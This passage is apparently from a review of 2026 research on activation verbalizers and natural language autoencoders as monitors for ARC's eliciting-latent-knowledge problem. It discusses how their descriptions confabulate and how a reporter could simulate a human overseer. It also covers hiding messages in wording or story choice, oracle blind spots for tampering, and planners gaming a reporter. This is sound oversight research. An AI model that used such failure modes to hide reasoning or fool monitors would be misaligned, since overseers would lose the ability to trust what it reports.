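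Nobody could check these descriptions directly, so the researchers changed things that should affect the model's suspicion of being tested. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the measured rate. A simulator of a human reader would probably have passed this test too, because a person would also find realistic prompts less suspicious. The measured rate also rose when the researchers added a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations, and fell when they subtracted it, even on evaluations where the written answers never mentioned a test. A simulator that used only the visible text would have had little basis for reporting these changes. The result shows that the verbalizer reads this direction, but not that the rates measure how strongly the model suspects a test.

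### How often the descriptions are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions' claims about the text the model had been reading, which are easy to verify. They found false claims at "a substantial rate" that stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than names and quotations. For example, the verbalizer's description of a text about Korean history included a royal chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several points in the text were also more likely to be true.

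These checks cover only statements about the input. An overseer cares more about statements of what the model has inferred, and there is usually nothing to check those against.

Research from the second half of 2026 has focused on this weakness. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation, and that a description can pass this test while being wrong about what the activation does. Similarly, a name tag can identify its wearer even if the job title on it is wrong.

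*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev took the 95.7% mainly as a sign that the training loop was working, not that the descriptions were good.

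Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, try to reduce the invention by having one model reconstruct the text that produced an activation and a separate model answer questions about that text, which people can inspect. Compared with the strongest earlier method, this recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist and 9.3 more of the details. But it turns the shortcut that worried Li and colleagues into an explicit step. In the vault example, the method would recover the video and the list of actions, which the owner already has, and leave out whatever the predictor had worked out from them.

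*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) examines whether a richer training signal could reward information that reconstructing a single activation misses. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. It distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can report, so the target model may still have noticed tampering that the oracle doesn't mention.

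### Is an inventive verbalizer a human simulator?

Like the human simulator, a verbalizer that answers from its own knowledge can give plausible answers without using what the target has inferred. Both pass any test whose answers are available from the input.

However, the verbalizers in these experiments make errors for a different reason than the human simulator does. The human simulator is wrong exactly where people are wrong, so people can't catch its errors. The verbalizers fill gaps with content to which they assign high probability, and they often produce claims that no careful reader would believe, such as that a text mentions a book it doesn't mention. These errors are easier to notice, and the existing evidence doesn't show that any of the verbalizers has learned to predict what the overseer would believe.

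Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders also differ in their training signals. An activation oracle trained on questions with known answers is in the same position as ARC's reporter, because its score doesn't depend on the activations. It could learn to simulate whoever wrote the answers, although part of its training is recovering text, which involves no human judgment to imitate. A natural language autoencoder's score depends directly on the activation, so a description that ignored the activation would score badly.

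This resembles the 2022 prize entries that rewarded a reporter for helping a second AI guess the predictor's activations. ARC objected that the reporter could hide messages in its wording or its choice of story. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for messages in the wording by shuffling the points in each description, paraphrasing it and translating it into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the meaning. But these changes would not remove a message hidden in the choice of story, because they leave the story the same.

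Some evidence suggests that false statements carry information. Deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction most, but deleting false claims related to the text harmed it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Mentioning a chronicle that isn't in the text, for example, may still help the reconstructor identify the subject as Korean history. The trend was noisy, and this is far from the deliberate-looking code in ARC's counterexample. Still, false claims can help reconstruction, so better reconstruction alone can't be relied on to remove them.

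### Current models and ARC's worst case

On current models, these methods already find things that people would otherwise miss, even without a guarantee that their output is correct. Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the existing checks, as long as it makes different mistakes. An auditor can treat a verbalizer's description as a lead and confirm it by other means, as the researchers did with the replies in Russian.

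The experiments also bear on ARC's worst-case premise that a translation can be longer than the predictor. A linear probe that reads 4,096 activations has only 4,097 adjustable numbers, while the model it reads may have billions. When such a probe works on questions it was not trained on, the part of the translation it performs must be short. This supports the optimists' view of present-day networks, at least for topics like geography and arithmetic. It is weaker evidence about future predictors, because today's language models learned from human writing, which human concepts help to predict.

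Negative results generalize more easily than positive ones. Farquhar and colleagues' theorem holds for any model, however advanced, so negation consistency alone will never identify what a model knows. The finding that verbalizers can answer from their own knowledge is less general, but any later method has to rule out that failure.

None of these experiments included a planner searching for actions that would make the reporter output "yes", which is one of the features that make the vault problem hard. A method that ranks cases where the diamond is present above cases where it is missing 95% of the time could be valuable for checking a fixed set of programs but worthless against a search through millions of plans.

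The experiments also lack a model that knows something nobody in the laboratory knows. Mallen and colleagues describe a partial substitute called sandwiching, in which experts withhold the true answers while people who know less than the model try to elicit them from it. This can expose a reporter that simulates the less informed group, but one that simulates the experts would still pass. The test also stops working once the model knows more than the experts.
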